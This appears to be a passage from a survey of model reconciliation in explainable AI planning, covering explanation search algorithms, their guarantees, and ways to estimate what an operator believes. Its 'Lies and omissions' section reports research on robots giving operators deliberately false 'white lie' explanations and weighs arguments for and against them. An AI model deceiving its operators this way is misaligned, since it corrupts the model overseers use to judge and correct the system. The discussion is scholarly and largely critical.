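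The proof also suggests another way to compute an MCE. A program can express whether an explanation of size 0 exists as a quantified Boolean formula, run a solver on it, and repeat with size 1, size 2, and so on until the answer is yes. The 2022 paper proposes this method without testing it.

### Finding explanations with hitting sets

Vasileiou and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that can rule out many sets with one failed test. It represents each model as a *knowledge base*, a collection of logical statements. For a planning problem, the statements describe which facts hold and which actions occur at each time step. To explain why a plan of *n* steps is optimal, the method looks for statements that let the operator deduce that no plan reaches the goal in fewer than *n* steps.

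The method uses *minimal correction sets*. A correction set is a group of the system's statements whose removal stops the conclusion from following, even with the operator's own knowledge added. It is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect. Every explanation must include at least one statement from each correction set, because otherwise the whole explanation would remain after the set was removed, and the conclusion would still follow. A set that includes at least one member of every group in a collection is a *hitting set*, so the smallest explanation is a smallest hitting set for the correction sets.

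Vasileiou and colleagues trace their algorithm on an abstract example with five statements, which could describe a robot's choice of route:

1. The robot will take the corridor or the stairs.
2. Taking the stairs requires a ramp.
3. There is no ramp.
4. Taking the stairs requires a full battery.
5. The battery is not full.

It follows that the robot will take the corridor. The operator knows statement 3 and one irrelevant fact, so cannot reach that conclusion. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

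- It tries an empty explanation, which fails. It finds the correction set {2, 4}, because without those two statements the robot could take the stairs. Any explanation must therefore include 2 or 4.
- It tries {2}. The operator can now rule out the stairs but does not know that the corridor is the only alternative. The new correction set is {1}.
- It tries {1, 2}, a smallest set that hits both {2, 4} and {1}. The conclusion follows, and the algorithm stops.

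The robot could also have justified its choice with statements 1, 4 and 5, but that explanation is longer. At each step, the algorithm tests a smallest set that contains at least one statement from every correction set found so far. Any valid explanation must also contain at least one statement from each, so none can be smaller than the set being tested. The first set that is a valid explanation is therefore also a smallest one.

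Vasileiou and colleagues compared this method with the 2017 version of the MCE search on twelve planning problems, with a limit of 1,500 seconds. When they deleted either one precondition or one effect from each action in the operator's model, both methods finished within 18 seconds. When they deleted several preconditions and effects from each action, the older search ran out of time on all twelve problems, while the new method took 0.2 to 136.5 seconds. The new method was slower on one BlocksWorld problem with a precondition and an effect missing from each action, taking 125 seconds compared with 9.5 for the older search.

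The method also solved logic puzzles unrelated to planning. For one puzzle, it took 92 seconds to find the smallest explanation, which contained 708 statements, more than most people would read.

Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) object that this is not quite the original problem, partly because the logical definition only adds statements to the operator's knowledge. The algorithm removes an operator's belief if it contradicts the system's knowledge, but not every false belief does. For example, if the operator wrongly thinks that some action outside the plan would open a shortcut, the two knowledge bases may still be consistent. The operator will then keep believing in the shortcut, however many true statements the system adds.

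Another objection is that the method first explains why the plan works and only then why no shorter plan exists. Suppose a plan fails in M_O because one action has an unmet precondition. The system could tell the operator that the action has no such precondition, or that an earlier action satisfies it. Either correction makes the plan work, but the second might also seem to make a shorter plan possible, which the system would then have to rule out with more facts. A program that chooses a correction without considering whether it suggests shorter plans can therefore produce a longer explanation than necessary.

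Hitting sets are also useful for repairing faulty models. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes a 2025 method that takes plans that should work and plans that should not, and uses hitting sets to decide how to edit the model's actions.

### Newer methods and hybrid systems

In June 2026, Sreedharan and Bercher observed that most methods for model reconciliation still relied on blind breadth-first search and that the available heuristics were rudimentary. They proposed translating the problem so that planners built for other purposes could solve it. One translation produces a *Stackelberg* planning problem, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses the explanation and the follower looks for a flaw in it, which mirrors the two layers of the complexity result. The other translation uses actions with uncertain outcomes to generate and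 test possible shorter plans. In preliminary results the Stackelberg version had a clear advantage, though the aim was to find new ways to state the problem rather than to build the fastest solver.

In hybrid systems, quantities such as battery charge change continuously. *A Logic-based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2023) extended the logical approach to these systems by using a solver that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false statements. The method found most explanations in under a second and took 38 seconds at worst. These explanations show only that a plan works, because the encoding does not represent the cost of a hybrid plan.

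The same study compares the 2017 search with an earlier logical algorithm, which does not use hitting sets, on ordinary planning problems. On one BlocksWorld problem with a three-item explanation, the 2017 search took 62 seconds and the logical method took 297 seconds. With more of the operator's model deleted, the explanation grew to six items, and the 2017 search took 869 seconds while the logical method took 30 seconds. The 2017 search's running time depends heavily on the length of the explanation, while the logical method's depends mostly on the size of the knowledge base.

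In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Mir Md Sajid Sarwar considers an operator who expects a plan when none exists. In the main example, a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a certain cell. The operator doesn't know about some of the obstacles, or that spilled oil doubles the robot's battery use in certain cells. The program goes through the routes that the operator might expect:

- If a route uses a passage that M_S does not contain, the program reports this and drops every other route through that passage.
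- If the battery would run out even in M_O, the operator has no reason to expect the route, and the program skips it.
- If the route works in M_O, the program writes it out as linear constraints in M_S and finds an *irreducible infeasible set*, a group of constraints that cannot all hold, although any smaller part of the group can. This identifies a stretch of the route where the battery runs out, and the program then skips other routes that contain it.

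Explaining a single route took about 0.2 seconds on average, but the number of routes grows exponentially with their permitted length. For one warehouse problem, the program took 2.9 seconds to process all 64 routes of up to 10 steps, and 13,119 seconds (more than three and a half hours) to process 98,862 routes of up to 15 steps. That one run accounts for most of the 1,387-second average over all twelve tests.

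The longer run produced three missing passages and 41,513 infeasible stretches of route. Sarwar's method collects reasons route by route and does not search for a smallest set of differences. Sarwar also leaves corrections to the continuous part of the operator's model for future work. In the warehouse example, the operator's map and the robot's differ in battery use only where there is oil, so a single correction about the oil could replace all the infeasible stretches.

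## Checking what a minimal set guarantees

A deployer can easily read too much into an MCE's mathematical guarantee. When Fetch's operator hears that moving requires a tucked arm, the guarantee covers only what that operator will think of one delivery. It doesn't cover the robot's next task or whether the robot is right.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

If E is an MCE for the plan π\*, then

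C(π\*, M_O + E) = C\*(M_O + E).

No plan in the operator's updated model costs less than the system's plan, and no smaller set of true differences achieves this. The equation describes a real operator only under certain conditions:

- The system has estimated M_O correctly. The M_O that the program searches is only an approximation. As Sreedharan and colleagues remark in their 2021 paper, there is no PDDL inside the human's head.
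- The operator accepts every correction in E and changes no other belief.
- The operator compares plans by cost and finds cheaper ones as well as the planner does.
- The plan is optimal in M_S to begin with.

An operator can break the condition about other beliefs just by making an inference. Someone told that Fetch must tuck its arm before moving may guess that this keeps the robot steady, and that Fetch must lower its torso for the same reason. The guess about the torso is correct, since it is fact (b), but {a, b} is not complete, so the operator now expects a separate crouch and the plan looks wrong again. An operator told {a, c} could make the same guess without this problem, because that explanation is monotonic.

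The equation also permits ties, so it gives the operator no reason to prefer the system's plan to another of equal cost.

### A second task for Fetch

Suppose the operator has heard only (a), and the delivery now makes sense. Next, Fetch has to drive from location 1 to location 2 with nothing to carry. It starts with its arm tucked and its torso raised, so it crouches before moving. The operator thinks Fetch only needs its arm tucked, so they expect it to move at once and find the crouch as puzzling as they first found the tuck.

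An operator who steers by hand has a worse problem, because they would leave out the crouch and the robot could topple. Sreedharan and colleagues' paper includes a photograph of a Fetch with a fractured head, which they attribute to a mistaken model of the robot's actions.

A monotonic explanation does not prevent this. The table adds a third task, in which Fetch makes the same drive but starts with its arm out and its torso lowered, and has to tuck first. The assumption is that a robot with a tucked arm lowers its torso by crouching, although tucking again would add the same cost to the plan.

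| The operator knows | Delivery | Drive from arm tucked, torso raised | Drive from arm out, torso lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | makes sense | expects no crouch | makes sense |
| (a), (c) | makes sense | expects no crouch | makes sense |
| (b), (c) | makes sense | makes sense | expects no tuck |
| (a), (b) | expects an extra crouch | makes sense | makes sense |
| (a), (b), (c) | makes sense | makes sense | makes sense |

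Each of the two MMEs, {a, c} and {b, c}, fails to explain one of the drives. The pair {a, b} explains both drives but not the delivery. Only the full difference explains all three tasks.

This is because monotonicity is defined by varying what the operator knows while the plan, the starting facts and the goal stay fixed. Starting facts and goals are part of a model, so a new start creates a new pair of models and a new reconciliation problem. A designer who wants an explanation to cover several tasks can require the equation to hold for the system's plan in each of them. In a larger domain, the smallest set that meets this requirement may still be much smaller than the full difference, because many differences may not affect any of the tasks. But the guarantee covers only the tasks the designer included.

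Explaining each task as it comes up can go wrong in another way. Fetch gives (a) for the delivery and then (b) when the operator questions the crouch. The operator now knows {a, b}, so the next delivery no longer makes sense until Fetch adds (c), even though its plan is the same as the first. Every message was true and as short as possible, yet the operator has heard all three facts after three surprises. If Fetch had started with {a, c}, adding (b) after the drive would have completed the set, and the delivery would have made sense throughout.

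### When the system's model is wrong

Now suppose the operator knows all three facts, and Fetch is about to drive with its arm tucked and its torso raised. A faulty sensor reports that the torso is down, so Fetch sets off without crouching. The operator can see the raised torso and asks why Fetch didn't crouch. The two models differ in only one starting fact, so the MCE, the MME and the full difference all give the same correction, that the torso is down. The correction is false and Fetch may topple, but it still counts as a valid explanation, as it would if the rescue robot mistook a shadow for an opening.

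The wording of the message matters a great deal. An operator who believes the false message "My torso is down" gives up a true belief. If the message is instead "My sensor reports that my torso is down", which is true, the operator learns what has gone wrong.

Researchers differ on whether to allow for such errors. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) describes the usual assumption that the agent's model is the ground truth, reasoning that an explanation comes from the agent's perspective. Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 paper says that the robot's model need not be true, but that the robot can explain only what it believes. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) gives the true model of the task its own symbol, M\*, separate from the human's and the AI's models. Without a separate true model, a program can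 detect that the operator and the system disagree, but it cannot represent the possibility that the operator is right.

Some systems let the operator reject a correction. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, which helps expert planners with decisions such as how to fight a city's fires. In one example, RADAR proposes a plan that includes alerting fire chiefs, which the commander did not expect. The two corrections in its MCE are that deploying big engines requires an alert and that deploying rescuers does too. The commander accepts the correction about rescuers and rejects the one about engines. RADAR then plans again with the commander's version, and the new plan needs no explanation.

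The wheelchair-mounted robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* also accepts new facts from its user. If it explains that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot overwrites its belief. If it has not detected an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. Users can correct only the robot's beliefs about the current scene, because teaching it a new object or skill often takes an expert.

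The robot's developers tested these abilities on 40 recorded episodes, running each one three times. The robot gave the right explanation in every run where an object was missing from its model, and in 79% of runs where a precondition was unmet. Its recovery suggestions were right in 78% of runs. Many of the precondition errors came from obscure names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. A glossary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions from 79% to 92%. The developers have not yet run a user study, and they did not test what happens when the user is mistaken. The robot accepts what the user says about whether a drawer is open, so a mistaken user could cause it to replace correct information with false information.

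In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the operator and the system can refute each other's arguments. The operator opens with a question, the system supports its decision, and the exchange continues until the operator signals that they understand. Vasileiou and colleagues call this last move "understand" rather than "agree" because the operator may still think the decision is wrong. The dialogue can therefore expose an error in M_S, but its purpose is to convey the system's view, not to correct it.

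### Lies and omissions

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes an honest system, which avoids asserting anything it does not believe, from a truthful one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods. Fetch with its faulty sensor is honest but not truthful. Model reconciliation enforces honesty by allowing only edits that agree with M_S, but a programmer can remove that restriction. Sreedharan and colleagues explain in their book that the same search can then make any edit to M_O, so it can produce lies.

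For Fetch, this allows many more candidates. One delivery involves eight facts, such as "the arm is tucked", and five actions. Each fact can hold at the start or belong to the goal, and each can be a precondition, an added effect or a deleted effect of any action. Leaving costs aside, that makes 8 × 2 + 8 × 3 × 5 = 136 possible single edits, only three of which are true corrections. According to the book, telling the truth may therefore be computationally easier.

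One of the false edits is "putting the block down requires a tucked arm". It makes the four-action plan optimal, as (a) does, so the test for completeness does not distinguish between them. But an operator who believed it might drive the robot with its arm out and tuck the arm on arrival.

That lie is no shorter than the truth, but *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes one that is. A rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. A truthful explanation has to mention every pile of rubble, whereas the false claim that a certain door is blocked would explain the route by itself.

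They asked 147 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk about this white lie and other ways of misleading a teammate. One group of 49 imagined working with a human teammate, a group of 50 judged a robot working with a human, and a group of 48 imagined having a robot teammate. Most people were clearly for or against. About 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of the white lie. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell if the teammate was human but held up if it was a robot. Whether a human or a robot was deceiving the human generally made little difference.

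Sreedharan and colleagues' book cites this survey as evidence that lay users are open to deception that is guaranteed to help the team. That reading is generous, because participants rated a statement that already described the lie as explaining the route more effectively. Much of the support for lying to a human also disappeared once the human was likely to discover the lie.

The case for white lies rests mainly on their results. In a rescue, a short message may save time compared with a full explanation, and some true explanations may take an operator too long to process. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, cite earlier research in which people cooperated more with machines that had some built-in dishonesty. There is a precedent in medicine, where doctors have long withheld information that they thought would harm a patient's recovery. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also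 discuss placebos in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), an earlier version of their paper. Placebos can relieve symptoms although the doctor knows they have no clinical effect.

They also give several reasons why the medical comparison may fail:

- *Consent.* A patient who does not know the whole truth cannot fully consent to treatment. In Chester v Afshar (2004), the court held a surgeon responsible for not mentioning a 1% to 2% risk of paralysis, although the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. It is unclear what consenting to deception by a machine would involve.
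- *Cumulative harm.* A placebo depends on the patient's trust in the doctor, and trust erodes as people learn that doctors deceive them.
- *Autonomy.* Patients expect to regain their independence at the end of treatment. People's relationships with machines generally have no such end point.

A system that lies must also correctly predict the consequences of the lie. If the commander marks the open door as blocked, they may send another team the long way round. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people may judge a robot more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake.

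*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* considers negotiation, where the answer depends on whether a party has invited trust. A system that offers its operator an explanation has surely invited trust. The operator's scepticism is not a reliable protection against a lie. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception*, found that a plausible overall story persuaded people even when they distrusted some of its details. The case against white lies seems stronger when the operator will go on supervising the system, because the lie gets one plan accepted by damaging the model that the operator will use to judge the next.

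Omission is harder to condemn, because every short explanation leaves something out. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their book that one could call a minimal explanation a lie by omission, since it may rely on the operator's remaining false beliefs. This criticism applies more to {a} than to {a, c}, which is monotonic. But {a, c} still leaves out (b), which anyone steering the robot needs to know.

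Leaving some differences out of an explanation is reasonable when the operator only watches the system, but harder to defend when the operator also controls it. An operator who hears everything may miss what matters, and people also select what to include when they explain things. Doctors, for example, give patients less detail than they give other doctors. A system can reduce the problem by labelling its explanation as partial and offering the full difference on request.

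### The designer's aims

Even the full difference covers only the robot and its task, not the aims of whoever designed them. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, argue that explaining the agent can hide those aims. For example, the stated aim of a recommendation system is to find products the user will enjoy, while its designer wants the user to spend more.

In their main example, an operator helps a robot choose a route to a flag. The robot can move only in the direction it faces, and each quarter turn takes an action. The designer wants the robot to pass some advertisements so that the operator sees them, and therefore starts the robot facing left and places boxes that narrow a passage on another route. The operator does not know that the robot is too wide for the gap. Ordinary model reconciliation corrects this by telling the operator that the robot is wide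 and can pass only through wide spaces. This is true and justifies the route past the advertisements, but it does not tell the operator why the boxes are there.

Caglar and colleagues propose an explanation in two parts. The robot's part is a set of differences that makes the plan optimal in the updated M_O, as before. The designer's part shows how the design serves the designer's goal, and it has two components:

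- any further differences the operator needs in order to see that *every* optimal plan now meets the designer's goal;
- a counterfactual, meaning a change to starting facts under the designer's control that would allow an optimal plan that does not meet that goal.

In the example, the counterfactual is that the robot would have taken a route that avoids the advertisements if the boxes had not been there. The program minimises the total number of changes across both parts. A counterfactual may not exist, for instance because the robot would have passed the advertisements without any intervention. The explanation also need not be monotonic.

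The method can only test a suspicion about the designer's goal. Someone has to supply the suspected goal and a list of the facts that the designer could have changed. Caglar and colleagues expect users to run it themselves, as an outside tool, because a designer may prefer to keep such influence hidden. On 20 benchmark problems, finding both parts took 8 to 76 seconds on average, compared with less than half a second for an MCE. The designers' goals in these tests were randomly chosen facts, so the tests measured only computing time and length.

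Caglar and colleagues then ran a study with 120 people, split equally into three groups. In each of six scenarios, a robot recommended a route past advertisements, and the participant could accept it or choose another. Participants received fixed pay, so watching advertisements lowered their hourly earnings. One group saw no explanation, another saw only the robot's part of the explanation, and the third saw both parts. Three scenarios offered two routes, and the other three added a third route that the robot could not complete.

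| | No explanation | Robot's part | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the ad-free route, two options | – | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Chose the ad-free route, three options | – | 35.0% | 9.2% |
| Chose the impossible route, three options | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| Trust in the robot (mean score) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trust in the designer (mean score) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Learning the designer's aim made people much less likely to avoid the advertisements, and they trusted the designer more. Their comments suggest that they understood the explanation. Several wrote that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements, and one worried about "failing the brief" by choosing another route. Caglar and colleagues conclude that participants often tried to help the designer and had little reason not to, since each advertisement added only a few seconds. The designers were also the researchers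 paying the participants, which gave them a reason to cooperate that users of a shopping site would not have. The study shows that disclosing an aim does not by itself lead people to protect their own interests, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a company whose aims cost them money.

When asked which part of the explanations had been most useful, people who saw only the robot's part hardly mentioned the advertisements. Those who did generally expressed confusion. One complained that nothing explained why the robot took the route with advertisements when both routes were the same length. Such a tie satisfies the equation for a complete explanation, and it lets a designer decide which of two equally good plans the robot chooses.

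### What a deployer may claim

These claims assume that an exact search found the set and that every edit had to agree with M_S.

| A deployer may claim | A deployer may not claim |
|---|---|
| In the system's model, no plan for this task costs less. | This is the best plan in reality, or the only one at this cost. |
| If our estimate of the operator's beliefs is right, these corrections are enough to justify this plan. | The operator will understand the plan or agree with it. |
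| No smaller set of true model differences would be enough. | These are the only differences, or the most important ones for safety. |
| For an MME: no other fact about the system's model will undo the explanation of this plan. | The operator can now predict the system's next plan, or steer it safely. |
| Every correction matches what the system believes. | Every correction is true, or the explanation leaves out nothing that the operator needs. |
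| The plan achieves the goal in the system's model. | The goal, or the design of the system and its surroundings, serves the operator's interests. |

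## Estimating what the operator believes

So far, Fetch has known which of the three facts its operator lacks, but a real robot has to guess. Suppose the operator has used similar machines, so there is a 30% chance that they already know fact (b), that moving requires a crouched torso. If they don't know it, Fetch can explain the delivery with (a) alone, that moving requires a tucked arm. If they do know it, explaining only (a) leaves them expecting a separate crouch, so the plan still looks wrong to them.

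### Possible conditions and robustness

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, write such guesses into the operator's model. They divide its preconditions, effects, starting facts and goals into *known* conditions and *possible* ones, and give each possible condition *f* a probability p(*f*) of being in the real M_O. With *k* possible conditions there are 2ᵏ candidate models. The likelihood of a candidate M is

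L(M) = ∏ p(*f*) × ∏ (1 − p(*f*)),

where the first product covers the possible conditions that M contains and the second covers those it lacks. The *robustness* of an explanation E is the probability that it works, which is the total likelihood of the candidates in which it makes the plan optimal:

R(E) = Σ L(M), over every candidate M with C(π\*, M + E) = C\*(M + E).

For Fetch there are two candidates. The operator knows none of the three facts (probability 0.7) or knows only (b) (probability 0.3).

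| Fetch says | Works if the operator knows nothing | Works if the operator knows (b) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | 0 |
| (a) | yes | no | 0.7 |
| (c) | no | yes | 0.3 |
| (a), (c) | yes | yes | 1 |
| (b), (c) | yes | yes | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent, but the things operators know rarely are. Someone who has read the manual probably knows both (a) and (b), and someone who hasn't probably knows neither.

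Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the probabilities come from an earlier learning process, for example one that fits models to plans the person has made. They concede that nobody is likely to have a large set of such plans, and in their tests they treat all possible conditions as equally likely.

### One explanation for every candidate

A *conformant* explanation has a robustness of 1, so it works whichever candidate is the real one. In the table, {a, c} and {b, c} are conformant.

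These two pairs are also the MMEs for Fetch. This is because a conformant explanation would have to hold for every combination of the three facts if Fetch had no information about which of them the operator knew, and that is exactly what monotonicity requires. An MME is therefore the shortest explanation that is safe to give an operator whose beliefs are unknown, provided that the system has listed every mistake the operator might be making.

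A conformant explanation may include things the operator already knows. In a version of the rescue scenario, the robot is unsure about four items in the commander's model, which gives sixteen candidate models. Its conformant explanation is that it can't use its hands, that clearing a passage requires a hand, and that a certain path is not clear. The commander already knew the second of these. Sreedharan and colleagues worry that such redundancy will annoy people and reduce their trust. A designer can discourage it by making the search penalize corrections to uncertain conditions more heavily than corrections the operator definitely needs, but sometimes no explanation consists only of the latter.

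Checking sixteen candidates separately would mean solving sixteen planning problems for every set of corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this by building just two models:

- The *most relaxed* model makes the task as easy as the uncertainty allows. It includes every possible starting fact and every possible effect that makes something true, but no possible precondition, goal or effect that makes something false.
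- The *least relaxed* model makes the task as hard as possible by doing the reverse.

Preconditions in these models never require a fact to be false, so extra facts can't make a plan fail. A plan that works in the least relaxed model therefore works in every candidate. Any plan that works in some candidate also works in the most relaxed model, so if no plan beats the system's plan there, none beats it in any candidate. A set of corrections is conformant when the system's plan passes both tests. The test in the least relaxed model only requires running through the system's plan to see whether it works, while the test in the most relaxed model requires finding an optimal plan.

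With Fetch's explanation (a), the robot's plan is optimal in the most relaxed model, where moving doesn't require a crouch. In the least relaxed model, moving does require a crouch and tucking doesn't provide one, so the plan fails and the search rejects (a). With (c) added, the plan passes both tests.

With this trick, searching for an explanation took 292 seconds for 16 candidates, while finding an MCE for each candidate in turn took 936 seconds. For two candidates, the times were about the same (11.1 and 11.0 seconds). Finding separate MCEs would also have given the robot up to 16 explanations and no way to choose among them.

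However, the two tests only show whether an explanation is conformant. They don't measure its robustness, which is 0.7 for (a), and the search never uses the probabilities. A designer who would accept a robustness of 0.95 to get a shorter message has to go back to checking candidates.

### Several operators at once

The same method can produce one explanation for a whole team. A condition counts as known if it appears in every operator's model, and as possible if it appears in only some.

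Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that must collect tools from a teammate inside a building before it surveys a room. The teammate and the commander outside both think one path is clear when it is blocked and another is blocked when it is open. The teammate also wrongly believes that the last corridor before the room is blocked. They expect different plans, and neither expects the robot's. The robot's explanation corrects all three errors, although only the teammate needs the correction about the corridor.

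Separate explanations would be shorter for some team members, but they could leave the team with inconsistent beliefs about the building. Sreedharan and colleagues leave the choice to the designer because the best choice depends on the task and how the team works together.

Merging the models can also create candidates that match nobody. Suppose one Fetch operator knows only (a) and another knows only (b) and (c), and the robot's plan already makes sense to both. In the merged model, all three facts are only possibly known, so the candidates include someone who knows none of them and someone who knows only (a) and (b). Fetch would give both operators two facts they didn't need. With a small team, it is better to check each person's model directly.

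### Asking before explaining

The robot can ask the operator what they know instead of covering every possibility. A *conditional* explanation is a plan for a short conversation in which each answer determines what the robot asks or says next. For example, Fetch could first ask whether its operator knows (b). If they do, it only has to add (c), that tucking also crouches the torso; otherwise, it only has to say (a).

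This depends on the wording of the question. The formal method assumes that a question reveals what the operator believes without changing it, but Sreedharan and colleagues give the example "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" Anyone who answers no has just learned that it has. If Fetch asks, "Do you know that moving requires a crouched torso?", the operator then knows (b) whatever they answer, and (a) alone will no longer work. Fetch should then say (c) in both cases, which amounts to giving the conformant explanation {b, c}. An open question, such as "What does the robot have to do before it moves?", avoids this.

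To find a good conversation, the program searches a tree in which each step is a statement or a question, and each question has a branch for either answer. A standard search would add up the costs of both branches, which makes questions look expensive even when one answer would end the conversation. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the longer branch:

cost of asking = 1 + (cost of the shorter branch) + γ × (cost of the longer branch),

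where γ is between 0 and 1. In their experiments, γ was 0.4. For Fetch, both branches contain one statement, so asking first costs 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. Stating (a) and (c) outright costs 2, so the search would not ask. The 30% chance that the operator knows (b) plays no part in this calculation. If it were 1%, the cost of asking would be the same.

*Anytime* explanation looks for an acceptable conversation quickly instead of searching for the shortest one. The program makes assumptions about what the operator knows and searches in depth for any set of corrections that works under them. It then checks the assumptions with the operator and, if they are right, gives the explanation. Otherwise, it uses the operator's answers to narrow the search and continues.

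Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) compared the three approaches on 30 problems, ten each from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. They deleted five random conditions to create each operator's model and made three conditions uncertain. A program answered the questions truthfully in place of the operator. The table shows averages over the 30 problems, using the first solution that the anytime search found.

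| | Conformant | Conditional | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Questions | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Statements and questions | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Computing time | 253 s | 387 s | 20 s |

Asking the operator questions made the explanations shorter but gave the operator more to deal with overall. The conformant explanations contained 3.7 statements on average, of which 1.7 concerned uncertain conditions that the operator might not have needed to hear about. The anytime search never took more than 30 seconds, whereas each of the other two methods took almost half an hour on its slowest problem. However, the quality of the anytime search's explanations was less predictable. On one BlocksWorld problem, it produced nine statements where the other methods needed two.

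Only tests with people can show whether a question burdens an operator more than a redundant statement does. The user studies in the 2021 paper left out these three kinds of explanation, on the grounds that they differ from ordinary ones only in how the system estimates M_O.

### Using the operator's vocabulary

An explanation can contain the right facts and still fail because the operator doesn't know the words. In *PLEASE*, Vasileiou and Yeoh point out that if the system includes in M_O only what it is sure the operator knows, M_O will be nearly empty and the explanation very long. If it includes guesses, the explanation may make no sense to the operator. As a compromise, they require only the parts of M_O the system is confident about and a list of task-related terms that the operator recognises, even if the operator doesn't know how those terms bear on the task.

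The method then removes unfamiliar terms through a logical operation called *forgetting*. To forget a term, the program combines each pair of statements that the term connects, keeps the result, and discards every statement that mentions the term. One of Vasileiou and Yeoh's abstract examples could describe a robot's choice of route:

1. The route is uphill.
2. The battery is below 20%.
3. If the battery is below 20%, the robot is in reserve mode.
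4. If the route is uphill and the robot is in reserve mode, it takes a detour.

An explanation for an operator who has never heard of reserve mode can leave the term out. Forgetting the term merges statements 3 and 4 into "If the route is uphill and the battery is below 20%, the robot takes a detour". The explanation then has three statements and still leads to the same conclusion, because forgetting a term preserves every conclusion that can be stated without it.

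Forgetting too much makes an explanation useless. If the operator recognised none of the terms and the program forgot them all, the explanation would shrink to "The robot takes a detour because it takes a detour". Vasileiou and Yeoh therefore set a maximum length. The program starts with an ordinary explanation and tries forgetting different sets of unfamiliar terms until the result is short enough. This guarantees that the explanation is within the limit, but it may still contain unfamiliar terms.

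On twelve planning problems, the program took only slightly longer than it took to find the ordinary explanation. The maximum length was usually 80% of the shortest ordinary explanation, which didn't always help much. For example, the longest one went from 85 statements to 68.

Vasileiou and Yeoh also tested the idea on 120 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each participant supervised an imaginary robot on a five-by-four grid and sent it to a location. The robot went there but also transmitted some data, and the participant received an explanation of why. The researchers had replaced some of the terms with Greek letters and told each participant what one, two or three of the letters meant. In each of these three groups, 20 people received an explanation that used only the terms they knew, and 20 received the standard explanation. All participants rated their explanation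 on seven five-point scales.

Among people who knew one or two terms, the personalised explanation scored significantly higher than the standard version on all seven scales. Among those who knew two terms, it scored 4.45 for helping them understand the robot's decision, compared with 2.60 for the standard version. Among people who knew three terms, the difference was significant on only three scales, mostly because they rated the personalised explanation lower than people who knew two terms did. Vasileiou and Yeoh say this needs further investigation.

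The standard explanation was a weak baseline because it contained symbols that participants could not interpret. The ratings also measured only how well participants felt they understood. The researchers decided which terms each participant knew, so the study doesn't show how a system would find that out.

### Degrees of belief

In the methods above, an operator either believes something or doesn't. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* allows for degrees. It represents M_O as a list of statements with weights, where a higher weight means greater certainty. Each possible state of affairs ω then has the probability

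P(ω) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of the weights of the statements true in ω),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An explanation no longer has to prove its conclusion to the operator. It only has to make the conclusion more probable.

One of the paper's examples could concern a robot that takes a ramp because the lift is out of order. The operator believes, with a weight of 2 each, that the power is on and that the lift can't be out of order while the power is on. At first, the probability that the robot will take the ramp is 0.5. The robot could tell the operator two things:

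- "The lift is out of order." Alone, this leaves the probability at 0.5, because the operator doesn't know what the robot does when the lift fails.
- "If the lift is out of order, I take the ramp." Alone, this raises it to 0.55.

Together the two statements raise it to 1, if the operator accepts them. But the operator gives the pair a probability of only 0.09, because they think the lift must be working. The robot should therefore also explain that the lift can fail while the power is on, which raises the pair's probability to 0.5.

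The paper calls the overall improvement *explanatory gain*. It adds the improvement in the conclusion to the improvement in the explanation's own plausibility, each on a logarithmic scale with base 2:

log(1 / 0.5) + log(0.5 / 0.09) = 1 + 2.47 = 3.47.

The paper ranks competing explanations by their gain plus a bonus proportional to how probable the new statements and the rejected beliefs were beforehand. Rewarding probable new statements makes sense, because the operator will accept them more readily. The bonus for rejected beliefs is harder to justify because, other things being equal, it favours explanations that require the operator to give up the beliefs they are surest of.

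The weights can also express either how sure the operator is or how sure the system is about what the operator believes, and the paper uses both meanings. An operator who is unsure whether the lift works might welcome a brief reminder. But if there is an even chance that the operator is certain it works, the robot should be prepared for the operator to disagree.

The tests used benchmark problems with random weights and did not involve people. Within 500 seconds, the probabilistic algorithm solved 24 to 28 of about 37 planning problems, depending on how much was missing from the operator's model, compared with 22 to 25 for the non-probabilistic version. On random logic problems, it solved fewer than the non-probabilistic version, 20 or 21 compared with 23 to 29. The paper assumes that the system already has the weighted list and leaves how to obtain it to later work.

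### Updating the estimate during a conversation

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, obtain the probabilities by talking to the person. The system starts with a set of equally likely candidate models and updates their probabilities after every argument. Each update requires an estimate of how certain the person is of their own argument, or how far they trust the system's.

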